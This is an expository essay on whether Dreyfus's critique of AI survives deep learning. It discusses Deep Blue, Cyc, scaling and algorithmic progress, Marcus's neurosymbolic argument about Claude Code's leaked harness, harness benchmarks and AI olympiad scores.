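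The epistemological assumption is harder to judge, because a trained network is itself a formal object. Anyone with the weights and enough time could work out its next word by arithmetic. So if the network behaves intelligently, some set of explicit rules does reproduce intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus had already answered a version of this point by observing that planets do not solve equations as they orbit, although a computer that solves the equations can predict their positions. A computer could likewise simulate the physics of a brain in principle, but its rules would describe chemistry, not what the person was thinking about. In the same way, a network's rules describe weights and activity levels. Its success requires only the weak assumption that some computation produces the behaviour, not the strong one Dreyfus attacked, that somebody could write down what people know about medicine,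 say, as rules about medicine.

Receiving input as discrete tokens does not commit a language model to the ontological assumption, because a token is not an independent fact. Dreyfus quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy looking for his toy box. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could tell that "pen" here means a child's enclosure and not a writing tool. Current language models do this easily. A model starts with the same vector for "pen" wherever the word occurs, and its later layers change that vector according to the surrounding words.

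A neural network doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions in the form Dreyfus criticised. Dreyfus largely agreed. According to Brey, he found the basic ideas behind neural networks compatible with his own. Both sets of ideas treat knowledge mainly as know-how acquired through experience.

### Counting out

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, reconstruct Dreyfus's main argument as a diagnosis of a recurring pattern. In game playing, puzzle solving, translation and pattern recognition, researchers had striking early successes, made confident predictions and then stalled. Dreyfus thought the successes came from problems that suited "counting out", which means going through possible moves and replies and choosing the most promising. He held that people do something else that does not reduce to counting out, and that the harder problems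 were the ones where people rely on it. Early success was therefore no sign that the same methods would solve the harder problems. Dreyfus called the inference that they would the first-step fallacy.

This is an argument to the best explanation. It doesn't prove that counting out must fail, because slow computers could have produced the same pattern.

Chess is the best test of it. According to a popular story, Dreyfus said that computers would never play good chess and then lost to one. He did lose to an MIT program, in 1967. But Martin and Williams found that the story grew out of a passage in his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which only recorded that an early program had lost to a ten-year-old. On the other hand, the report did list chess among "uncomputable games". Spelled out, the reasoning behind that label goes like this:

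1. If chess is computable in practice, a program must trace every line of play to its end, use a mathematical shortcut, or search selectively with heuristics.
2. No program can trace every line. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games.
3. Chess has no mathematical shortcut.
4. Heuristics will not be enough, because expert players cannot put what they know into rules.
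5. So chess is not computable in practice.

Nim has the kind of shortcut that step 3 rules out. Players take turns removing as many matches as they like from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, which in binary are 011, 100 and 101. The winning rule is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Only the middle column is odd here, so the player takes two matches from the row of three, leaving 001, 100 and 101. A player who keeps this up will win without looking ahead, and a machine called Nimrod played this way in 1951. Nobody has found such a shortcut for chess, but Dreyfus gave no general argument that none exists.

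Step 4 contains his boldest claim. A rule such as "do not give up a queen for a pawn" holds only when other things are equal, and part of an expert's skill is seeing when to break it. The Dreyfus brothers later argued that beginners follow rules, while experts with thousands of hours of practice see what a position calls for. If they are right, a programmer who interviews a grandmaster will learn only the rules that beginners use.

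### Deep Blue's store of games

Martin and Williams argue that IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov partly by using a method that step 1 leaves out. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When the position on the board matched one in those games, the program checked which move the earlier player had made and how that game had ended. It also considered how often players had chosen the move, how strong those players were and whether commentators had remarked on it. Moves that did well got a bonus in Deep Blue's evaluation. If a move had a strong enough record, the program played it without searching.

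Brey instead describes the store as a database of Kasparov's past games. Martin and Williams's version is more reliable because they draw on articles by two of Deep Blue's developers.

The store held the moves grandmasters had played, but not their reasons. Nobody had to turn their skill into rules, so the program could benefit from the kind of unstated know-how that Dreyfus thought would always be out of reach. His conclusion about chess could therefore be false even if his claim about experts was true.

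Martin and Williams probably overstate the importance of the store, because most positions in the middle of a game have never occurred before, and Deep Blue had to search in those. But the search also counts against Dreyfus, because step 4 holds only if a program needs heuristics as good as an expert's judgement, and rough ones were enough for a very fast machine. Programs can also learn without any human games. Dreyfus himself reported in 1992 that a backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. AlphaZero later learned chess the same way and far surpassed human players.

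Training on human text resembles Deep Blue's use of its store. A written apology, proof or piece of advice records what someone did with words, but usually not the rules they followed, if any. A network that learns to predict such text picks up some of the skill that produced it. Martin and Williams suggest that one could almost call Deep Blue's store an early large language model, written in chess notation.

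The comparison holds for the source of the knowledge but not for the mechanism. Deep Blue looked up exact positions and got nothing from the store when there was no match, whereas a language model learns by adjusting weights, which lets it continue sentences that nobody has written before. Brey did not expect Deep Blue's success to carry over to fields such as medicine, because nobody could make them resemble a finite, formal game. That was reasonable in 2001, but one system can now learn much of what is known in medicine from text, without anyone formalising the subject first.

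The comparison is limited in a way that favours Dreyfus. The record of a chess game contains every move, but text leaves out most of what people do with their hands and much of what they never think to mention.

### Generalising as people do

The Dreyfus brothers welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, but they suspected that networks were only "getting a deserved chance to fail". They worried about generalisation, because a useful network has to treat new cases as people would, and examples alone do not determine how people would treat them. The sequence 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number doubles the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two each time. Most people find one answer more natural, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus held that this shared sense of what is reasonable is a large part of intelligence.

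A designer can restrict a network to certain kinds of generalisation. But then, they argued, the designer has supplied the intelligence, and the network will fail when the context changes. To generalise as humans do without that help, it would need human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can move and get hurt.

In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story about an army project. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs without them. It did well until they tried new photographs, on which it failed completely. The original tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source for the story, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence, but networks can indeed pass a test for the wrong reason.

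Dreyfus also asked where a learning machine's goals would come from. In chess or route-finding, the problem determines what counts as success. Ordinary life has no such standard, and people do not need one because they judge whether an action is appropriate by their needs and feelings. He concluded that symbolic researchers had to write down everything people understand just by being human. Network researchers avoided that task but had to build a machine enough like a person to learn as people do, which he thought at least as unlikely to succeed.

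Language models avoid much of this dilemma. They learn a largely human sense of which things go together from text that people wrote, and developers then reward the answers that people prefer. Dreyfus asked how a machine could know what "it" refers to in "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it," it would be the window. He thought a reader has to imagine wanting a dog or being on the wrong side of a pane of glass. Current language models get such cases right, although they have never had either experience.

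A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models' common sense comes from writers who had bodies and needs. That's true, and it fits Dreyfus's remark that the people who choose a network's training examples supply its intelligence. But the claim that somebody needed a body is much weaker than his original claim that the machine itself needs one.

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, argued that Dreyfus's central point still applies to deep learning and big data, because computers have no body, childhood or culture and so are not in the world. Fjelland concluded that general AI is impossible in principle. Dreyfus was more careful in 1992. He wrote that nobody had proved even symbolic AI impossible, and he thought engineers might in principle copy the brain's mechanisms.

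Schuering and Schmid's *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) asks whether hybrid AI, which combines learned and symbolic components, has refuted Dreyfus, and concludes that it has come closer but has not succeeded. One of its examples is a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid killing a person. Schuering and Schmid argue that the car only carries out what its designers built in, even though the choice looks ethical. More generally, they hold that such systems predict what they should do but do not know what they are doing.

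This makes the argument harder to refute but less useful. If a system can do everything a person with common sense would do and still only be predicting, no result could count against Dreyfus, and we can no longer tell from his view what machines will fail at. Schuering and Schmid also suggest that developers cannot build a creative machine because they cannot put into words how creativity works. That would have been a fair objection to an expert system, but networks have learned to use grammar and recognise faces without their developers having to describe how.

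### Bodies and robots

Brey distinguishes two versions of the claim that intelligence needs a body. The first is that a mind cannot work without one. This is plausible for catching a ball but not for abstract thought, since people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason. The second is that a mind cannot develop without a body, and evidence from children gives this version better support. Their first words are about things they see and handle, and they first use numbers to count objects. Abstract thought may reuse skills that began with moving things around.

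Dreyfus had to account for the case of Madeleine, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that could move through the world, and might have needed all of them to understand what she heard. That is a fair reply about Madeleine, but a language model trained only on text has none of these things and still acquires a good deal of common sense. Even if children need bodies to develop abstract thought, it does not follow that machines do.

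Dreyfus also had doubts about machines with bodies. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), a leading AI researcher at MIT, ridiculed his argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. He complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think there was none. Papert was right at least about ping-pong, which robots have since played against people.

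In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* described a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success.

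These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that what a model learns without a body is useless for controlling one. But even the best language model failed in 39 of its 100 attempts, all in simulation, and packing parts in a factory is closer to a microworld than tidying a stranger's kitchen is. Neither robot has anything at stake, so the results don't test Dreyfus's deeper claim that human needs and vulnerability determine what people find relevant.

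That claim can still be tested if its defenders name things that a machine without needs will keep getting wrong. Several of the old examples, including the pen, the dog in the window and the game of ping-pong, no longer work as tests. A better one comes from Dreyfus's 1992 book. The 1973 oil crisis changed conditions so much that even the people training a network might not have known the right answers to give it. He wrote that a system in that situation needs to notice that its old lessons no longer apply and learn new ones by itself. Sutton, who opposes hand-written rules, makes nearly the same complaint about language models today.

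## The case that the ideas are old and only data and computing power changed

Deep learning's advocates and Dreyfus's followers disagree about how much AI's assumptions changed. Another view is that they did not change recently. Researchers were already training neural networks in the 1950s, when the first symbolic programs were written, and today's networks are built on the same basic idea. On this view, earlier networks disappointed because computers were slow and data was scarce, and networks work now because computers are fast and data is plentiful.

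### From the perceptron to AlexNet

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. After a wrong answer, the training rule shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which the US military funded, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, says the weights were motorised potentiometers, in effect dials turned by a motor, and calls the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware".

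In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a single layer of weights can do. The usual example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and constant *b*, a perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

- neither input is 1: *b* ≤ 0
- only the first is 1: *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* > 0
- only the second is 1: *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0
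- both are 1: *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0, but adding the other two gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

Adding a hidden layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is 1, another switches on if both are 1, and the output is 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. But most researchers knew of no practical way to train hidden units, because a weight in an early layer affects the error along many paths.

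Backpropagation adds up the effects along all those paths. Suppose raising an early weight slightly raises hidden unit A by twice that amount and hidden unit B by the same amount. Suppose the error rises by 3 for each increase of 1 in A and falls by 4 for each increase of 1 in B. The total effect is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the error rises with the weight and the algorithm lowers the weight. By working backwards from the output, the algorithm gets this figure for every weight in one pass. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, though others had worked it out earlier.

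Much of the rest is also older than it looks. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates many of the ideas behind the deep learning revolution to twelve months in 1990–91 at his own laboratory in Munich. He is not a neutral judge, but Bell Labs was already training networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s, and the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. In 2012 AlexNet, a network by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, beat every rival in the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin. It ran on graphics chips and had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the Bell Labs digit network of 1989.

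Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, agree that the basic idea has stayed the same. They attribute recent successes to scale, new training methods and new architectures, especially the transformer, a 2017 design that lets information at one position in a text direct the network's attention to another.

### A rival school with another name

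The historian Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM why such an old idea could look new. The funding proposal that gave AI its name listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest, but by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks. By then, people who worked on learning machines called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. Many were in engineering schools, and Rumelhart was in a psychology department.

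IBM's work on speech recognition shows how separate statistical learning was from AI. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to encode linguists' knowledge and instead trained a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. Much of the training text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. IBM did not consider this work AI. Even in 2011, few machine learning specialists were interested when the chair of the main European AI conference invited them to join its programme committee.

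A rival community that had never shared the symbolic researchers' assumptions became dominant and eventually took over the name "AI". The usual account is that symbolic researchers learned from their failures and tried something else, but that is not how the assumptions changed.

### What the successes revealed about the tasks

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche argued in 2018 that we learn more about the tasks than about neural networks from deep learning's successes. Symbolic researchers expected a program to need knowledge about dogs, and some way to reason with it, before it could find a dog in a photograph. A network instead fits a function from pixels to labels, as a student fits a curve to measurements in a physics lab. Nobody knew in advance that a function compact enough to compute and learn would be able to recognize the dog. Finding out required more data, faster machines and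 better fitting techniques, but not a new theory of the mind.

Darwiche added that the standard of success had dropped. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, whereas someone reading a foreign web page is happy with any translation that is better than none. His point described the products of the time well, but it fits current systems poorly. A proof checker accepts only a complete proof, and language models now produce proofs that pass. Models that write out long chains of intermediate steps also no longer fit his description of a function that answers without reasoning.

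His main point holds up better, but it only partly supports the view that nothing changed. If tasks that seemed to need stated knowledge turn out not to need it, then one of symbolic AI's assumptions was wrong. Experiments, rather than a philosophical argument, led to this correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2008 to treating logic and neural networks as the only two choices. In the summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, they are two of many possible designs. The failure of a thousand logic programs is therefore little evidence for neural networks, which by 2008 had also failed for decades to produce general intelligence. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, belong to neither group. They calculate with probabilities and can learn from data, but their parts stand for things a person can name. Minsky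 (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, also refused to take either side. Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound, but the track record of neural networks improved greatly soon after he wrote.

### Measuring ideas against resources

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 digit network, which made it possible to measure what later ideas added. Training had taken LeCun's team three days on a workstation, but it took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images were lost, so he shrank pictures from a later collection to the same size. He then added modern techniques step by step, and separately tried a larger training set.

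| Version | Error rate on test images |
| --- | --- |
| Original result, 1989 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt with the 1989 methods | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure and training algorithm | 3.59% |
| Also training on slightly shifted copies of the images | 2.19% |
| Also switching off random units in training, and using simpler units | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with seven times as much data | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods with seven times as much data | 1.25% |

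Modern methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent, and the extra data alone cut them by about a third. In this small test, ideas mattered more than data. Karpathy checked each change on the same test images, which probably makes the later results look slightly better than they should. After running out of easy improvements, he concluded that cutting the errors much further would take a bigger network, which a 1989 computer could not have trained in a reasonable time.

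The evidence on language models covers a far larger range but is less direct. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The computation developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. By that estimate, algorithms would account for a little over a third of the combined gain, counted in factors of ten.

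Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the factor of 22,000 by removing modern components from a small transformer and retraining it. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of language network, with the transformer, and this gain grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that it would have needed 77 times as much at the computing budgets of 2017.

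The move to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, makes up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, on a logarithmic scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. If they are roughly right, more than data and computing power changed, because the same computing budgets would have achieved much less without the transformer. But the transformer helped far more at large computing budgets, so the credit can't be cleanly divided between the new idea and the added computing power.

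### Cyc: symbolic AI at scale

If resources were all that mattered, symbolic AI should have improved with them too. The most determined attempt to scale it up was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat had written programs that discovered mathematical concepts and new heuristics, but they soon stopped making discoveries unless he kept adding ideas of his own. He concluded that they lacked common sense and that people would have to write it down.

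In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his staff entered, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Missing facts of this kind caused mistakes, such as Cyc's inference that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. The plan was to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading, and later to have it run its own experiments. Around 1990, Lenat expected the reading to begin by about 1995.

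By 1995, 100 person-years of work on Cyc had produced about a million statements, but the system still could not learn by reading. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that it was ready for commercial use. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

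Cyc had paying customers. At the Cleveland Clinic it helped turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database queries, and Lenat said that 95 per cent of the statements it used there were already in Cyc. That is some evidence that its general store of knowledge was useful. But the known applications look much like those of ordinary expert systems and database tools, and the company published no results on standard public tests.

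Two problems stopped Cyc from going further. It was supposed to gain much of its common sense by reading, but it needed common sense to resolve the ambiguities in English when translating text into its formal language. Reasoning over so many statements was also slow. The staff wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, and in 2010 they turned off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

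Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Cyc was a reasonably fair test of whether people can state what an intelligent system needs to know, because it had steady funding and lasted almost forty years under a leader who believed in it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". He may be right, but language models have since learned most of the kind of knowledge that Lenat's staff typed in, which leaves little reason to enter it by hand.

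Cyc was a much poorer test of explicit symbols because it scaled up human labour. Its stock of statements doubled about every six years, while the computing budgets of notable AI models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, or more than 4,000-fold over six years. Faster computers could not write Cyc's rules. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that deep learning needs so little engineering by hand that it can easily use more computation and data. A fair test of explicit symbols would need a program that learned its own symbols and rules from data on a scale comparable to deep learning's.

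### Old, but still different

An approach can be old and still rest on different assumptions from its rival. Rosenblatt's machine learned its weights from examples while Newell and Simon were writing rules for theirs, so from the start the two schools disagreed about the role of stated knowledge and explicit symbols. This history refutes the claim that deep learning reflects a recent change of mind, but not the claim that today's systems rest on different assumptions from MYCIN's.

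A different foundation does not guarantee success, as the decades before 2012 showed. Anyone whose method has failed can claim that it only needed more computing power, but we can test that claim by checking whether results keep improving as resources grow. Neural networks have kept improving over a very wide range of resources, whereas Cyc grew thirtyfold after 1995 without learning to read.

If growing resources produced much of AI's progress, further progress also depends on that growth continuing, and no budget can quadruple every year for long. A shortage of chips, power or money could slow AI down even if every assumption behind it is correct. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the largest gains from better algorithms came from methods that help most at large scale, so a shortage would probably slow those gains too.

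## The case that current systems succeed by combining networks with symbolic tools

Gary Marcus argues that AI has improved recently because engineers combined neural networks with programs that work on symbols. In his view, networks learn well from examples but generalise poorly beyond them, and symbolic programs do the reverse. Such combinations are called neurosymbolic systems, and their explicit symbolic components include rules, code and proof checkers. If Marcus is right, today's AI again rests on some of the assumptions that deep learning's advocates say it dropped.

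### Marcus's argument

A small example shows the weakness he has in mind. Suppose engineers train a simple network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The last output unit has its own weights, and its correct output in training is always 0, so it learns to output 0 whatever the input. Given 0011, the network returns 0010. A program with the rule "output equals input" copies any number, but it can't learn a new rule from examples. Large language models copy digits without trouble, so the example illustrates the worry but doesn't show that current models still have the problem.

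In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus complained that networks had almost nothing like a database record, which keeps the facts about one person or object together as they change. He saw three options: networks that carry out symbol manipulation, networks that work without it, and hybrids. Most researchers had chosen the second, and he attributed this choice to the sociology of the field. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still find that large models have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. They call hybrids the most promising path, particularly where a system needs structured knowledge and people must be able to trust and explain its results.

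In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus argued that this advance was Anthropic's Claude Code, and that it was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He pointed to print.ts, a file in its newly leaked source code, which he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He wrote that McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised it at once. He put AlphaProof and Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for letting a model run programs, in the same category, and concluded that adding some symbolic AI can do much more than scaling alone.

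In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises a hybrid planning system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. But he grants that its designers built it for one purpose, and he calls the whole approach a starting point.

### Four ways to combine networks and symbols

"Neurosymbolic" covers designs that have little in common. The product 48,271 × 9,386 = 453,071,606 can come out of at least four of them:

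1. *Rules in charge*: an accounting program calls a network to read the handwritten figures on a form. Ordinary code then does the multiplication.
2. *A network with tools*: a language model reads the question, writes a one-line program and asks the harness to run it. The exact answer comes back as text. A model can send a proof to a proof checker in the same way.
3. *Rewards from a checker*: in training, the model makes several attempts and a program compares each one with the right product. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. A common method scores them 1 and the others 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25. The right attempts end up with +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25, so training makes the first kind likelier and the second kind rarer. Afterwards the model works without the checker.
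4. *Written working*: the model writes 48,271 × 9,000 = 434,439,000 and 48,271 × 386 = 18,632,606 as text, then adds them. Anyone can read these symbols, but no stated rule guarantees that a step is correct.

Many systems mix these designs. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, which the rules of the game decide. The philosopher Rothschild notes in *Language and Thought* (2025) that it also runs a conventional search when it plays. Businesses have moved from one design to another. A columnist for the Argentine news site Infobae who builds such systems for companies recalls that until 2025 builders wrote rules for each case and used the model only to draft text or extract data, and that the model lost track of the task when left to run ten steps in a row on its own.

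*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the symbolic side as approaches based on explicit symbol manipulation. This definition covers systems in which rules are in charge and networks that use symbolic tools. It fits less well for a model trained on rewards from a symbolic checker, because the checker is no longer present when the model is used. When a model writes out its working, the text contains symbols, but no separate component applies rules to them.

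### What the leaked file does

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update, exposing about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak revealed the harness but not the model's weights.

Marcus's figures for print.ts match those in a post he linked to, Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which cites the file as an example of bad engineering. The post repeats one programmer's inventory of the 3,167-line function. The function starts the agent's run, handles interruptions, limits the rate of requests, logs in to Amazon's cloud service, loads plugins and switches between models, but the inventory includes no knowledge of how to write or repair a program.

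Ozaki, in *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent*, and 0xlumos, in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, both place the central loop outside this file, in query.ts, which all of Claude Code's interfaces share. The pattern matching that attracted the most attention after the leak was in yet another file and looked for swear words to detect frustrated users.

The harness runs the usual loop, in which the model sends requests and receives results. In Ozaki's example, a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model requests a test run, then uses the failure log to choose the next step, such as opening a file or editing a line. Greyling, in *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, stresses that the harness has no planner and no decision tree. The model supplies the programming knowledge and also chooses the next step, whereas MYCIN stored its medical knowledge in rules and used a hand-written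 procedure to choose the next question.

In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London describe the same simple loop, with most of the code in the systems around it. The most quoted number about the leak comes from their online summary, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, which classes 98.4 per cent of the code as deterministic infrastructure, such as permission checks and error recovery, and 1.6 per cent as "AI decision logic". Greyling traces the split to a community estimate, so the figures are approximate.

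This number covers only the lines in the harness, not the model's weights, so it doesn't support Marcus as it may seem to. Ozaki points out that the same harness would fail with a weaker model. Some of the lines only draw the screen, and Willison (2026) quotes an engineer on the Claude Code team who compares the display system to "a small game engine". If the estimate is roughly right, it is evidence against Marcus, because very little of the hand-written code decides how to do the task.

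A reader replying to Marcus's essay objected that companies had wrapped generative models in symbolic logic almost from the start. OpenAI, for instance, used simple string matching to flag unwanted GPT-3 output. The objection is fair, because if any conventional code around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, then adding a login page that checks passwords is enough, and calling Claude Code neurosymbolic doesn't explain why it works better than earlier products. The word "symbol" became too broad to be useful in the same way when people stretched it to cover every string of zeros and ones.

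Hand-written rules provide a guarantee that training does not. Infobae gives the example of a model that has to answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. In OpenAI's test in August 2024, a model relying on training alone got the format right 93 per cent of the time, and adding a rule that blocked any departure from the format raised this to 100 per cent. A company can also tell a model never to refund more than $500, but only a limit in the payment program guarantees that it won't. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. These rules limit what the model may do but contain hardly any of the knowledge it needs for its work.

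### Strong models in small harnesses

If the logic in Claude Code's harness made the difference, the same model should do much worse without it. Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines that gives the model one tool, a command line, makes this easy to test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode. They used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects. The table shows how many tasks three of the models solved, with repeated runs separated by commas.

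| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 11, 10 | 24, 23 | 36, 37, 36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 15, 13 | 21, 20 | 37 |
| OpenCode | 11, 11 | 27, 27 | 38 |

Replacing the Qwen model with Opus 5.5 inside Claude Code adds about 26 solved tasks. Moving Opus 5.5 from Claude Code to the 100-line harness does not reduce the number of tasks it solves. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did.

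Recent studies suggest that agents' results depend more on the model than on how elaborate the harness is. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, while a far more elaborate harness reached 77.6 per cent with Opus 4.5. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and concluded that the big ones differ from the smallest in safety, recovery, cost control and room for extensions, more than in whether they complete the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on sequences of coding requests and found that none of three fuller harnesses raised any model's pass rate.

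Other comparisons find large effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, when the same model is used with different harnesses. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a harness adapted to the model's memory features can also raise scores greatly. Some of these gaps reflect how well the testers connected each harness to the test. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools help weaker models that cannot express the intended actions through a command line, but can hinder stronger ones.

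So the evidence for Marcus's claim about what made Claude Code better is weak, at least in programming. The evidence that networks benefit from tools is much stronger. Mini-SWE-agent's single tool gives access to every program on the computer, including search tools, compilers and test suites, all of which apply exact rules to symbols. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task for all three models it examined, with harness, programming language and length of run held constant. The tests may not have caused the difference, because a model that is on the right track may be more likely to test its work. Still, a human programmer would also do worse without a compiler or tests, and nobody has shown that a model can do without them.

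The knowledge is therefore divided between the compiler and the network's weights. The compiler contains a complete, hand-written definition of a valid program. The weights contain what the builders of an expert system would have had to extract from experts, such as which file is likely to hold the bug and which repair is sensible. These systems use symbolic AI's tools without its assumption that people must state the expertise.

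### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics should suit Marcus's argument best, because a proof is exactly the kind of object that symbolic programs handle well. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* gives the sequence of AI results:

| Year | System | Score out of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised theorem provers | 28 |
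| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think, working entirely in natural language; OpenAI's model got the same score | 35 |
| 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in one attempt; other models, including Claude Fable 5, also got full marks | 42 |

Marcus lists the 2024 systems among neurosymbolic successes. A year later, Google's model scored higher while writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Someone who thought reliable proof required a formal system would have expected it to use more formal machinery. The rise from 28 to 35 points amounts to a single problem, and the problems change every year, so the exact scores matter less than the model reaching gold-medal level without working in a formal language.

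This result suggests that a model doesn't need a symbolic component while it is solving a problem. Symbolic checkers may still matter in training, because developers reward models for answers that a program can verify, and a model may have learned careful reasoning partly from such rewards before it saw the olympiad problems. Checkers can also help after a model has produced a proof. Olympiad examiners can compare a proof with an official solution, but an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis has none, and a formal check can spare mathematicians a great deal of work.

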